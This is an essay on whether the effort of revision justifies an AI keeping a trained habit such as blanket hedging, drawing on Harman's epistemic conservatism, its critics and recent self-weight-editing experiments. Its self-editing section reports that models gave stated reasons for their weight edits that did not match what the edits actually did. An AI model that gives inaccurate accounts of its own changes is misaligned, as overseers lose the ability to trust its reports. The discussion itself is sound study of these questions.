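# Whether the cost of revision justifies keeping trained dispositions in a neural network

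## What it means to keep a belief or a trained disposition by default

People hold many beliefs whose sources they have forgotten. Someone may be sure that India has more people than the United States but not remember where they learned it. The philosopher David Christensen used this example in 1994, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* discusses it in a survey of arguments for leaving beliefs as they are. An AI system can be in a similar position. Suppose it reviews its answers and finds that it hedges all of them, even one about the boiling point of water. It can describe the habit but cannot say why training produced it. Maybe the people who rated its early answers liked caution, or the text it learned from was full of hedging.

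The person could check the population figures, and the AI could study its own workings and, if it has the means, change itself so that it stops hedging. But investigating takes effort, changing may take more, and a great many other beliefs and habits have equally obscure origins. The question is whether that effort is reason enough for the person and the AI to keep what they have without investigating. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that it is for people, because their memory and the effort they can make are limited. An AI that can rewrite itself has a different kind of memory, and revision takes a different amount of effort for it, so Harman's argument does not settle the question for the AI.

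The hedging habit is an unsupported disposition, meaning that the system has no recorded reason for it but has not judged it to be bad. If the system had examined the habit and judged it bad, it would be a rejected disposition, and keeping it would need a much stronger justification.

### How training sets the weights

A neural network takes in numbers that represent its input, multiplies and adds them in one layer after another, and produces numbers that represent its output. The multipliers are the network's weights, and they determine how it responds to any input. In a language model, the input is text split into word pieces, called tokens, and the output is a probability for each possible next token.

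Every calculation uses the same example network, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a real model of this size, Apertus-70B, which a group of Swiss institutions built and released with its data and code. Apertus-70B has 80 layers and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. The team estimates that 4,096 tokens are about 3,000 words, so 15 trillion tokens are roughly 11 trillion words.

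Training starts from random weights and improves them by gradient steps. In each step the network predicts the next token at every position in a batch of text, and a formula, the loss, measures how little probability it gave to the tokens that in fact came next. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss L for each weight w, meaning how fast L would rise if w rose. The step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

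new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, a small number. With a rate of 0.00001 and a slope of 2, one step changes a weight of 0.05 to 0.04998. In practice, the rule also averages in slopes from earlier steps. Apertus-70B reached its weights in about 1.1 million steps, each on 8.4 million tokens at first and 16.8 million later. The formula has no term for hedging or any other habit. If the steps produced hedging, they did so because hedging lowered the loss or came along with something that did, and they changed only the weights.

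This long first stage is pre-training. Fine-tuning trains the network further on a comparatively small set of examples. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes a common form in which people rate the model's answers, a second model learns from the ratings, and training then adjusts the first model's weights so that its answers score higher. Raters can reward truthfulness, brevity or elegance, and they could just as well have rewarded hedging. Retraining means starting again from random weights and training on the full body of data, which for the example network is another 15 trillion tokens.

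### Why a habit has no weights to itself

A disposition is a stable tendency of a trained system to respond in a certain way. In Apertus-70B, the disposition to hedge cannot simply be found in one part of the network and cut out. The model sends each token through all 80 layers, so it uses the same weights to hedge as it does to translate or add. A gradient step that makes an answer about medicine more cautious changes those weights too, and the update formula does not reserve any of them for caution.

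New abilities can be kept separate from the rest of a network if someone builds the separation in, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee it. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote new abilities into a small language model as extra weights behind gates. The gates stay at exactly zero until a particular kind of input opens them, so the model's computation on unrelated text doesn't change.

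In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that gives some idea of how abilities share weights. They took a model with 27 billion weights and 64 layers, and overwrote eight rows of one table of weights in layer 30 with noise. Accuracy fell from 58.5% to zero on maths problems, and from 93% to zero at clicking the right item in a screenshot. This is limited evidence of sharing, because the noise was 200 times as large as the ordinary variation in that table, enough to overwhelm whatever the later layers received. Capping the oversized values in the table, without restoring any of the original ones, brought maths accuracy back to 55.0%. The eight rows were therefore probably on a route that both abilities use, rather than where the model stored either one.

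A habit can depend on the whole network and still be changed by adjusting a few weights. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports that ordinary gradient descent could stop a small model from looping in its reasoning by changing as few as 140 weights, which raised its maths score from 15% to 40% or more. The AI cannot know whether hedging can be changed this way until it looks, and the search is part of the work of revision.

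### Systems that change their own weights

A self-modifying AI can choose and carry out changes to its own weights or those of its successor. Most language models do not do this, because developers train them once and then freeze them. In November 2026, however, several groups tested how much models could do with access to weights.

Fan and colleagues asked their 27-billion-weight model to fix a fault that resembles the hedging, which was that it often failed to stop. 80.5% of its answers hit the limit of 4,096 tokens, although 96% of the answers it finished were right. The model could read its weights, rewrite them with short programs and run itself a limited number of times, but it could not use gradients. It compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers and tried editing late layers, which made things worse. It then slightly weakened the difference between the two kinds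 of activity in layer 8, and accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. In a later version with an extra check on reserved problems, its best edit gained 6.6 points, but in five of the first eight sessions it withdrew and left its weights unchanged. Smaller versions of the model did badly, and the one with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

Changing weights for the better does not require understanding them. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) let a model of only 0.8 billion weights edit itself. In the best run from the original weights, its score on a set of school maths problems rose from 11.8% to 61.0%. The model's stated reason for the decisive edit was to undo a mistaken scaling by −1.9795, but the edit applied that scaling. Its entire explanation for another successful edit was a sentence about the price of a chair. Under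 one version of the procedure, random edits selected in the same way did about as well on these problems as the model's own (32.8% against 31.9%), though on harder problems random search with an equal budget found nothing.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gave frontier agents 42 tasks of this kind. The agents could write small working control networks, but they could not patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a hard one. An agent that cannot recognize when an edit is impossible also cannot estimate how much effort the search for it would take.

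In the two self-editing experiments, people chose the fault and supplied the practice problems. Fan and colleagues also told their model how its answers were failing before it began. The hedging AI does more on its own, because it notices a habit unprompted and has to decide whether dealing with it is worth the trouble. The five withdrawals don't count as keeping by default either, because the model had already done the work of looking by then.

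### Habits, beliefs and the norms of rationality

A disposition need not be a belief. A system with a stable tendency to answer that water boils at 100 °C at sea level may count as believing that claim, which is either true or false. A tendency to hedge, or to run on without stopping, can be useful or a nuisance, but it can't be true or false.

Some dispositions behave like beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 outputs on each of 500 cases in three fields, including kidney disease screening. The outputs were probabilities, decisions or bets. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some of the outputs predicted the others well. Smolin and Wilder interpret this number as a degree of belief. For weaker models, it predicted the other outputs much less well.

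Harman wrote about what people may rationally believe, so it matters whether norms of rational revision apply to language models at all. Hofweber and colleagues call a person with contradictory beliefs irrational, but a toaster arational, because the norms do not apply to it. They consider a model that has only had pre-training arational too, because its internal states serve to match its training text, which contradicts itself. They argue that fine-tuning for truthfulness can give a model real beliefs, and that those beliefs are then required to be consistent. But they do not extend this to revision over time. They count fine-tuning or editing a belief as "external modification", for which the question of rationality does not arise from the model's point of view.

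That verdict fits less well when the model tests an edit and then chooses it itself. Hofweber and colleagues base the verdict partly on the claim that nobody has made clear what would count as evidence for a language model. Scores on practice problems before and after an edit seem like a candidate.

Others doubt that the norms apply to language models at all. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that if language models think, they do so purely by association, which is arational, and not by inference. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further, arguing that developers can make such systems follow rules but that no design will make them responsive to norms.

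Measuring how well language models conform to a norm for revising beliefs does not settle whether they are subject to that norm. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models come closer to the standard rule for updating on evidence, whereas *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports large departures from it in models that answer without reasoning first. Both papers examined changes within a conversation, where the weights stay fixed. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace the wider disputes about these systems to deep disagreements over the nature of language and cognition, so they seem unlikely to be resolved quickly.

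The question about cost arises whether or not norms of revision apply to the hedging AI. If they do, the question is whether the AI may rationally leave the habit alone. If they don't, whoever runs the system still has to decide whether removing the habit is worth the cost.

### Cost, survival and identity

Someone may keep a belief or a habit for a reason other than the cost of revising it, such as the fact that it has survived so far. In Christensen's example, as described by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the believer knows that India and the United States are favourite topics in the family and that nobody has ever contradicted the belief, which is evidence that it is true. A person who flips a coin out of sight and simply decides to believe that it landed tails has no such evidence.

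A trained disposition has also survived chances to be removed. In the example network, about a million gradient steps could have removed it but did not, which suggests that it helped meet the training objective or at least did little to hinder it. But this may be only weak evidence that the disposition is worth keeping. The habit of running on without stopping also survived training, and it caused the model to lose most of its answers under the 4,096-token limit.

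Identity is another reason for keeping a belief. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) describes core beliefs that people keep mainly because the beliefs stabilize personal identity and guide inference, and less because of the evidence for them. Similarly, an AI whose developers gave it a cautious character might keep hedging because hedging is part of what makes it the system it is.

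The cost of revision differs from a habit's record of survival and its place in the system's character because it would no longer be a reason to keep the habit if examining and changing it took no time or energy. The other two reasons would be as strong as before. The cost of revision was never a reason in favor of the habit itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about beliefs, that saving time and energy is a pragmatic virtue and does not make a belief any better founded.

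The rest of this discussion concerns only the difficulty of revision as a reason to keep the hedging. That reason depends on how difficult revision is, so if someone found an easier way to locate and remove the hedging, the AI would have to reconsider whether to keep it.

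## Harman's argument from limited memory and effort

Harman's argument about forgotten sources comes from *Change in View* (1986), which treats principles of reasoning as principles for revising beliefs and intentions, not as principles of logic. People can use logic to discover that three of their beliefs cannot all be true, but logic does not determine which one they should give up or whether working that out is worth the time. Harman's rules are meant for people, who have little time and forget a great deal.

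### From limited memory to the right to keep a belief

Harman compares two theories of when one may keep a belief. Under the foundations theory, people may keep a belief only while they still have an adequate reason for it. Under the coherence theory, they may keep a belief without a recorded reason unless something counts against it.

Feldman (1989), in a review of the book, and Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, both describe the argument that Harman gives for the coherence theory. It has six steps:

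1. There is a limit to what people can remember, and to what they can retrieve from memory.
2. Anyone who followed the foundations theory would have to keep track of the original reasons for each belief.
3. Those records would include what Harman calls "an incredible number of mostly perceptual original premises", and all the intermediate steps from them to the belief.
4. People should not clutter their minds with unimportant matters, so they should not keep such records. In general they couldn't keep them anyway.
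5. Without the records, the foundations theory implies that people should abandon most of what they believe, which is absurd.
6. So the foundations theory is wrong and the coherence theory is right. One may keep a belief unless one positively believes that one's reasons for it are no good.

The record for the belief that India has more people than the United States might have to include the lesson in which a teacher gave the figures, what the teacher's words sounded like, and why the teacher seemed reliable. The believer would need a similar record for every other belief.

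The earlier steps don't fully support the last one. Even if the foundations theory is absurd, the coherence theory follows only if there is no third option, and Feldman thinks there is one. Millgram objects to the general pattern of inferring that an easier method is rational because another is difficult.

Harman concludes that one is justified in continuing to accept something fully "in the absence of a special reason not to" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This is his official statement of the principle of conservatism. He sometimes writes as if believing a claim could by itself justify it, but the Encyclopedia argues that he cannot mean this. If belief alone justified a claim, nobody could lose the justification for a belief they still held, and the problem of forgotten reasons would never come up.

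If the principle extends to habits, it covers the AI that hedges all its answers. The AI has no record of why training produced the hedging. Under the foundations theory, the lack of a record would by itself count against the habit. Under the coherence theory, the AI may keep hedging until it comes to believe that the habit arose for a bad reason, for example because raters mistook caution for accuracy. Learning this would not show that hedging is bad, but the AI could no longer keep the habit by default.

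### Rules for adding and dropping beliefs

Clutter avoidance, the rule behind the fourth step, also limits what people should add to their beliefs. Someone who believes that it is raining can infer that it is raining or Paris is in Peru, and any number of equally useless things. Harman's interest condition therefore limits new beliefs to those that answer questions the person wants answered.

Two more rules concern giving up beliefs. Under the get-back principle, people should not drop a belief that they could rationally reinstate at once. Someone who stops believing that a shop closes at six, but still believes that the sign on its door is correct and reads six, will infer the belief again. A similar rule would make sense for the hedging AI. If its developers' next round of fine-tuning would restore the hedging, removing it now would be wasted effort.

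Under the minimal change principle, people who do have to revise their beliefs should change as little as they can. Harman measures a change by counting the explicit beliefs added and dropped. Suppose someone believes that a shop is on Mill Street and then finds it on the High Street. Dropping the old address and adding the new one is a change of two. Keeping the old address by supposing that the new shopfront is a prank, that the map is out of date and that a neighbor is lying would be a change of three.

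Minimal change can't be the only consideration, because then the best revision would always be none. Harman, Bienkowski and colleagues (1987), in *Measuring Change and Coherence in Evaluating Potential Change in View*, balanced it against explanatory coherence, which is greater when more of a person's beliefs explain one another. They considered a simple test, that new beliefs must not outnumber new explanations, and found that it fails in ordinary cases. When Albert says that Jack is a philosopher, a listener normally and reasonably infers that Albert believes it and wants the listener to know it. These two new beliefs provide only one new explanation, of why Albert spoke, so the inference fails the test. Harman and colleagues instead proposed that each new item must connect, through explanations, to something that the person already accepts or finds obvious. They disagreed among themselves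 about whether counting was likely to work.

It is even less clear what to count in a neural network. One gradient step can change all 70 billion weights of the example network and barely change its behavior, whereas *A Bias in Disguise* reports that changing as few as 140 weights stopped a model from looping. The number of weights changed is therefore a poor guide to how much has changed in Harman's sense.

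### What the debriefing experiments found

The fourth step includes the factual claim that people do not generally keep track of their reasons. Harman supports this claim with experiments in which psychologists gave people false information and then took it back.

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two such experiments, with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. According to *Belief Perseverance*, a summary on the website Changing Minds, the experimenters told a third of the participants that they had judged 10 of 25 correctly, a third 17, and a third 24. Afterwards the experimenters revealed that they had fixed the scores in advance and assigned them at random. In the second experiment, other students observed the whole procedure.

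After this standard debriefing, participants and observers still largely kept their first impressions of the participants' ability at the task. Some participants received a longer "process" debriefing, in which the experimenters also discussed how impressions can outlast the evidence for them. This generally corrected these participants' mistaken views of themselves.

According to Harman, the participants kept their beliefs because they did not realize that the discredited scores were their only reason for holding them. They had not kept track of their reasons, so the coherence theory does not count them as irrational. Godden (2012), in *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm*, disagrees. The experimenters had told the participants that the scores were worthless, and Godden argues that even the coherence theory requires people to give up a belief in such a case.

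Godden has a point, since people are unlikely to forget within minutes where an impression came from. A later experiment suggests another reason why such beliefs last. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave people two case studies implying that taking risks makes someone either a better or a worse firefighter. They asked some of them to write down an explanation, then told them the case studies were fictitious. The beliefs persisted after the debriefing, partly, the researchers concluded, because people had invented explanations. This is a difficulty for the coherence theory, because an invented explanation ties a belief more closely to the rest of what someone thinks and so can make a groundless belief look better supported.

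The experiments support Harman's claim that people are bad at tracking their reasons. They are weaker evidence that people may rationally keep the resulting beliefs, and they don't show that such beliefs are very hard to remove. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, showed people a video of a theft and planted false details through leading questions, for instance that the thief took a camera when it was really a wallet. In a first study with 373 participants, some still endorsed the false details about a week after an ordinary debriefing. In a second study, with 439 participants, a fuller debriefing that named and described the false details eliminated the effect without participants needing better memories.

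### The cost of records and the cost of change

Harman's six steps depend on the burden of keeping records, and none of them involves the effort of changing one's mind. Harman mentions that effort only in passing, about twenty pages after the passage on records. It belongs to the part of the coherence theory about when to revise, which is when the gain in coherence is, in Millgram's words, "worth the cost of making the change".

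A person could have limited memory for reasons without finding it hard to change beliefs, or the reverse. Harman's argument would apply unchanged to someone who could change any belief instantly but could not remember reasons. It would fail at the first step for someone who had a complete record of their reasons but found every change of mind slow and exhausting. This second person could not defend an unsupported belief by saying that keeping records is too demanding, though they could still say that some corrections weren't worth the effort.

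The burden of keeping records supports a general policy of not requiring a recorded reason for each belief. It doesn't justify keeping a belief that someone has examined and found to be bad, because the missing record no longer matters at that point. Whether a change is worth the effort depends on what it would achieve in each case. That effort can sometimes justify leaving even a rejected disposition alone, if the disposition does little harm and would be hard to remove.

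Harman accepts that the argument about records depends on human limits. He concedes that someone with unlimited powers of record-keeping should accept things only tentatively, and so remain ready to reopen any question. People have to accept most things fully, which means they stop inquiring into them. An AI with plentiful storage would be closer to the unlimited reasoner than people are, so the argument would give it less justification for leaving its beliefs unexamined.

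Someone who becomes convinced that a belief is false has usually already stopped believing it, so for people the effort of revision may seem too small to matter. Memories can be harder to change. Greenspan and Loftus describe a study in which an interviewer led people to remember a childhood balloon ride that had never happened. After a debriefing, more than half of those who had formed the false memory retracted it, but another 38% still had the memory even though they no longer believed the ride had happened.

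A trained disposition is more like the balloon memory. Even if the AI judges that its hedging is bad, it will keep hedging until someone changes the weights, and that change may be expensive or damage something else. An argument for leaving weights alone therefore depends mainly on the cost of revision, which Harman mentions in passing.

### Christensen's coin and Vahid's reply

Christensen used the examples of India and the unseen coin to attack the principle of conservatism. Someone who has forgotten the source of the belief about India can cite no grounds for it and has no special reason to give it up. The same is true of someone who simply decided that the coin landed tails. If the principle permits the first belief, it should also permit the second, which is plainly unreasonable. Christensen concludes that the believer's background knowledge, not the principle, makes the first belief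 reasonable.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hamid Vahid replied in 2004 that neither case involves forgotten evidence. The person with the coin never had any evidence. The person who believes the claim about India has forgotten only who told them, and still knows that the source was reliable, which is enough to support the belief. The comparison therefore doesn't test Harman's claim, which is about forgotten evidence.

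Harman could also reply that the coherence theory does not permit the person with the coin to keep the belief. Someone who remembers deciding to believe in tails positively believes that they had no good reason to, and under the theory they should stop. The objection becomes harder to answer if the person later forgets how the belief began, because they could not then tell their groundless belief apart from a well-founded one.

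Vahid suggests that a belief may stay justified if it had adequate grounds at the start and nothing has undermined them since. A believer who forgot the grounds would lose only the ability to show that the belief is justified. On this view, a belief with bad origins would remain unjustified even if the believer completely forgot them.

McGrath (2007) rejects that consequence in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*. In McGrath's example, someone's six-year-old son gave them the false belief that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War, and they have since forgotten where it came from. They also know that there were three Punic Wars and that Rome fought them against Carthage. They can no longer tell the bad belief from the good ones. McGrath argues that dropping the belief about Hannibal would make no more sense than dropping the others, so it is rational to keep it.

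The hedging AI also cannot tell whether its habit had good or bad origins, so it cannot apply a rule that depends on those origins until it investigates.

### Trust in memory as a present reason

Feldman argues that Harman overlooked an obvious alternative to the two theories. People who lose their original reason for a belief often acquire a new reason. Feldman no longer knew why he believed that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York. But he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right, and that nobody had recently corrected him on this one. This gave him a current reason for the belief, which didn't require any record of how he had formed it.

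This blocks the fifth step of the argument. We can require a present reason for every belief without having to give up most of our beliefs, because trust in our memory gives us a reason for many of them at once, though not for all. Feldman imagines believing that it will be sunny next Sunday, the day of a family picnic, with no forecast and no grounds for trusting his memory about such things. Harman's principle permits him to keep this belief. Feldman thinks it is unjustified, and he seems to be right.

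Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, discusses a similar point using the example of someone who learned from a biologist that frogs have three livers and still believes it, but has forgotten the biologist. If this person generally forms beliefs about animal anatomy on good evidence, having this belief is evidence that they once had evidence for it.

McGrath doubts that reasons of this kind are enough to justify keeping remembered beliefs. A young child can rationally remember things without having any view about how reliable its memory is. Adults often lack the right sort of evidence too. McGrath is more confident that there were three Punic Wars than that it will rain later in the week, yet has better evidence for the rain if memory itself is set aside. McGrath therefore keeps a form of conservatism, but bases it on the nature of memory rather than on saving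 effort.

Feldman's alternative may be more practical for an AI than it is for people. The AI could test itself on questions with known answers to learn on which topics its unexplained beliefs tend to be right. For a habit such as hedging, it could compare how useful people find its answers with and without it. Neither test requires the AI to know why training produced the belief or habit. But the results would hold only for the topics and habits it tested, just as Feldman's success with politicians gives him no evidence about Sunday's weather. General trust in training would have protected the habit of running on without stopping, which Fan and colleagues' model also got from training.

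Other defenses of keeping beliefs would work even if revision took no memory or effort. Schwarz describes someone who builds an exact duplicate of their own body and surroundings, then wonders whether they might be the duplicate. If they went only by their present evidence, which fits both equally well, they would become unsure whether they had ever been to school. Schwarz shows that this would lead to a certain loss they could have foreseen. Before the duplicate is finished, they would pay $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if they once went to school. Afterwards they would think the ticket worth only $0.50 and would gladly sell it for $0.60, losing $0.30. Schwarz concludes that they should keep their earlier confidence, which is also more accurate. This defense is about avoiding error, so it doesn't support keeping a habit that cannot be accurate or inaccurate.

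### Saving effort when truth is not at stake

A more basic objection to Harman is that saving effort is a practical reason, and practical reasons don't show that a belief is true. Feldman complains that Harman never says what goal the rules serve. A politander might benefit from adopting whatever view is most popular with voters, and an employee might benefit from learning trivia because the boss rewards it. Feldman can't tell whether Harman's theory is meant to cover such benefits. McGrath points out that ordinary judgments about belief don't depend on them. When a friend emails to cancel lunch, it is rational to stop believing that the lunch will happen, whether or not this makes anyone better off.

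Harman's rules are easier to defend as advice about what to look into. The effort of checking a belief can excuse someone from checking it, but it isn't evidence for the belief. A cook who believes that beans need soaking overnight may be right not to spend an evening testing this, but the evening saved gives the cook no more reason to be confident that they do.

The objection that saved effort is not evidence of truth does not apply to a habit like hedging, which is neither true nor false. People keep plans, routines and tools for practical reasons, including the trouble of replacing them. Harman and colleagues already apply the rule of minimal change to plans as well as beliefs. In this respect, an argument from saved effort works better for many trained dispositions than for the beliefs it was designed for.

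The objection still applies in full to dispositions that amount to beliefs, such as the tendency to answer that water boils at 100 °C at sea level. It also applies to part of the hedging, because readers use hedges to judge how confident to be. Suppose that readers take the AI's "probably" to mean about 70%, but 99 out of 100 answers with that word are right. Those readers will be too doubtful by 29 percentage points, and the effort the AI saved by leaving the habit alone does nothing to correct them.

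The AI also needs to estimate how much harm the hedging does before it can decide that the habit isn't worth removing. That estimate is itself a belief, which can be wrong, and the effort needed to change the habit is no evidence that the harm is small. An AI that concluded the habit was probably harmless because it would be hard to remove would be making the mistake that Harman's critics warn against.

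Feldman's question about the goal also becomes harder to avoid. One can answer that the goal of belief is truth, whoever holds the belief, but hedging has no such shared goal, and keeping it helps some parties and burdens others. If the AI leaves the habit alone, it avoids a search and its developer avoids paying for further training, but its users go on reading qualifications that they may not need. The cost of revision can justify keeping the hedging only once someone has decided how much the users' time and confidence count against the savings.

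## Whether the difficulty of a method makes its alternative rational

Harman rejected the foundations theory because people would find it too hard to follow, and he inferred that an easier method is the rational one. Millgram calls this kind of argument a hardness argument. The case for leaving the AI's hedging alone could take the same form, since the habit would be difficult to find and change but is easy to keep. Millgram thinks Harman probably misjudged which of his two methods is harder, and that the inference would fail even if he had judged correctly.

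### Hard in practice and hard in principle

A problem is hard in practice if the person facing it lacks the time or memory to solve it but could with a bigger, faster computer that money can buy. It is hard in principle if no such computer would help. Millgram gives the example of a problem that a computer the size of the known universe could not finish even if it ran from the Big Bang until heat death.

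Computer scientists judge whether a problem is hard in principle roughly by how the work of solving it grows with the problem's size, n. The problem is hard if the work grows like 2ⁿ, but not if it grows like n² or n³. When n is 50, n³ is 125,000 and 2ⁿ is about 1.1 quadrillion.

Harman argues from the difficulty of a method twice in *Change in View*. His first argument, which comes before the one about records, is that people cannot revise their beliefs by assigning each a probability and recalculating whenever new evidence arrives. The formula he uses to update one belief in a system of n beliefs requires adding 2ⁿ terms, one for every combination of those beliefs being true or false. He concludes that belief must mostly be all or nothing.

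Millgram replies that the formula allows for the worst case, in which every belief bears directly on every other, whereas ordinary beliefs depend directly on only a few others. For example, what someone believes about the corner shop bears on what they believe about East Asian politics only through the belief that the newspaper sold there is a genuine copy of *The New York Times*. A Bayesian network represents these direct dependencies in a diagram, with arrows running to each belief from the few it depends on and a small table of probabilities for each belief. With 30 beliefs that each depend directly on at most three others, the tables hold at most 240 numbers, whereas a full list of combinations would have about a billion entries. Harman had shown only that one way of using probabilities is hard in principle.

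### Revising beliefs from recorded reasons

Harman himself acknowledges that keeping track of reasons is hard for people in practice but not in principle. Millgram points out that it is easy to program. When the program deletes a belief, it follows pointers to the beliefs that the deleted one supported and deletes any that have no other support.

The computer scientist Jon Doyle published a program of this kind in 1979 and later defended the approach against Harman and others. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle 1992) describes how such a reason maintenance system works. Each recorded reason has three parts: a list of beliefs the system must hold for the reason to apply (the inlist), a list of beliefs it must not hold (the outlist), and the belief the reason supports (the consequent). The system holds a belief only if it can trace the belief back, without going in a circle, to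 reasons that need no further support.

Suppose an AI agent has these three beliefs:

- K: the signing key is valid.
- M: the model signed with that key is safe to use.
- L: the library built on that model is safe to publish.

The agent's recorded reasons, written as (inlist; outlist; consequent), are (nothing; nothing; K), (K; nothing; M) and (M; nothing; L). If someone revokes the key, the agent deletes the reason for K and drops K. M then has no support, so the agent drops M, and then L for the same reason. If the agent had also audited the library separately, it would have a second reason for L and would keep it. The agent never needs to examine its beliefs about anything else.

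The example comes from *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which measured what happens when an agent does not record its reasons. The researchers gave a language model long simulated histories of work with packages, datasets and machine parts that depended on one another, then asked it to publish some of them. Each failure notice named only the thing that had failed, such as the key. The agent's memory still contained the statement that the library had passed its checks, which was true when the agent stored it. With this memory of separate facts, the agent published 62% of the items that had a failure further up their chain of dependencies.

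The researchers then had the memory record the reasons for each verdict and withdraw the verdict if those reasons no longer held. The figure fell to 0.3%, and the agent made 37% fewer checks than one that verified everything. But the method depends on capturing the reasons. When users mentioned the dependencies only some time after the agent's checks, it published 22.1% of the failing items. *PACMI* (2026) describes another memory system of this kind, which relies on annotations to link beliefs and cannot yet infer the links from raw text.

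Doyle's method therefore works for conclusions that an AI writes down along with their reasons. Training leaves no such record for the habit of hedging, so the method cannot trace the habit back to what produced it.

Where the reasons do exist, Doyle gives limits on the time needed to use them. If every reason depends only on holding other beliefs, as in the example, the time for an update is at worst proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs involved, and usually much less. If some reasons depend on the absence of a belief, the worst case is exponential. Suppose the system has a reason to believe that Anna is driving as long as it does not believe that Ben is, and a reason to believe that Ben is driving as long as it does not believe that Anna is. Either conclusion fits the reasons, so the system has to choose. Twenty separate pairs like this would allow 2²⁰ outcomes, or just over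 a million.

### The cost of measuring coherence

Under Harman's coherence theory, people should revise their beliefs when the gain in coherence justifies the change, so they need a way to judge how coherent a whole system of beliefs is.

Harman describes coherence loosely as a network of relations among beliefs, especially implication and explanation. Millgram draws beliefs as points and support as links between them. Each link has some chance of failing, because a belief can be true while another that it supports is false. In a coherent system, beliefs give one another a lot of reliable support. Measuring coherence would then involve calculating the probability that support gets from one belief to another by at least one route, a problem computer scientists call network reliability.

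The probability that a belief is supported becomes hard to calculate when the chains of support leading to it share links. Suppose a weather report supports the beliefs that it will rain all night and that the river will flood, and each of these supports the belief that tomorrow's match is off. If each link independently holds with probability 0.9, each chain holds with probability 0.81, and at least one holds with probability 1 − 0.19², or about 96.4%. If rain all night also supports the belief in the flood, the chains share links, so multiplying their separate probabilities no longer gives the right answer. Checking all 32 combinations of the five links holding or failing gives about 97.1%. With 300 links, this method would require checking 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of particles in the observable universe.

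Cleverer methods can handle many particular networks, but nobody knows an efficient exact method for all of them, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Millgram examines measures that are easier to compute and finds that they measure coherence poorly. For example, if coherence were measured by how short the chains between beliefs are, a system in which every belief was linked only to one central belief would count as very coherent. Small local improvements are also unreliable, because a change that makes one part of a network more coherent can make the whole less coherent. Millgram tentatively concludes that the coherence theory is hard in principle while the foundations theory is hard only in practice, which is the opposite of what Harman's argument needs.

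That conclusion is weaker now than it was in 1991, when Millgram knew of no way even to approximate network reliability. *Approximating two-terminal network reliability* (Feng, Fu and Guo, 2026) presents an efficient randomized method that works on any network. For n points, m links and a relative error of ε, its running time grows roughly as n × m / ε². With 1,000 beliefs and 5,000 links, estimating how well one belief supports another to within 1% would take something like 50 billion steps, multiplied by some slowly growing factors, which an ordinary computer can handle.

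Feng and colleagues also show that there is probably no efficient way to estimate, to within a given percentage of its true value, the chance that a belief's support fails. This limit on the result matters for well-supported beliefs. If one belief's support holds 99.9% of the time and another's holds 99.9999% of the time, the two numbers are nearly equal, but the first belief's support fails a thousand times as often.

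Millgram anticipated an appeal to approximate methods and argued that Harman is not entitled to make it. An approximate method checks for something that is not quite coherence, which Millgram calls "shmoherence". Harman gave up the foundations theory because it was too hard and made an easier substitute the standard of rationality. By the same reasoning, he should give up the coherence theory for the shmoherence theory. This is awkward for anyone who thinks rationality requires coherence. It is less so for someone who only wants to know which method to use, and Harman already treats coherence as second best to what a reasoner without limits would do.

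Harman also has a simpler answer. Under the principle of conservatism, people can keep a belief without measuring anything. They compare systems only when something prompts them to consider a revision. Millgram's result implies that revising is hard, which if anything makes keeping a belief more attractive. Feldman reports that Harman asks people only to avoid contradictions that are immediate or already recognized, not to check all their beliefs for consistency, which would itself be hard in principle.

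The same trade-off arises for language models. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that an agent should not spend all its time making its beliefs coherent at the expense of its other goals. A person who sees something confusing thinks about it for a while and then returns to other things. They also trained a model on sentences with known dependencies, such as that studying at a school of architecture makes someone more likely to be an architect. Then they edited single facts and compared the model's other probabilities with those of an ideal reasoner. The edits generalized poorly to related facts. An AI that changed one disposition in its weights would have to find and adjust the related ones separately, or leave them inconsistent with the change.

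### Ranking beliefs by how firmly they are held

Some philosophers hope to avoid both the records and the measurements. Peter Gärdenfors, who helped develop the best-known formal theory of belief revision, wrote in 1990 that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs". He added that reasons are seldom withdrawn, so the records would rarely be useful. In his approach, people rank their beliefs by how firmly they hold them, which he calls epistemic entrenchment, and give up the less entrenched first.

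Doyle objects that Gärdenfors never worked out how much effort either approach takes. In Gärdenfors's own example, someone believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat, and then learns that it isn't raining. Whether they should also stop believing that he is wearing the hat depends on whether rain is his only reason for wearing it, so the ranking of their beliefs has to be arranged differently in each case. The ranking therefore has to contain the same information as a record of reasons, and the person has to update it whenever those reasons change.

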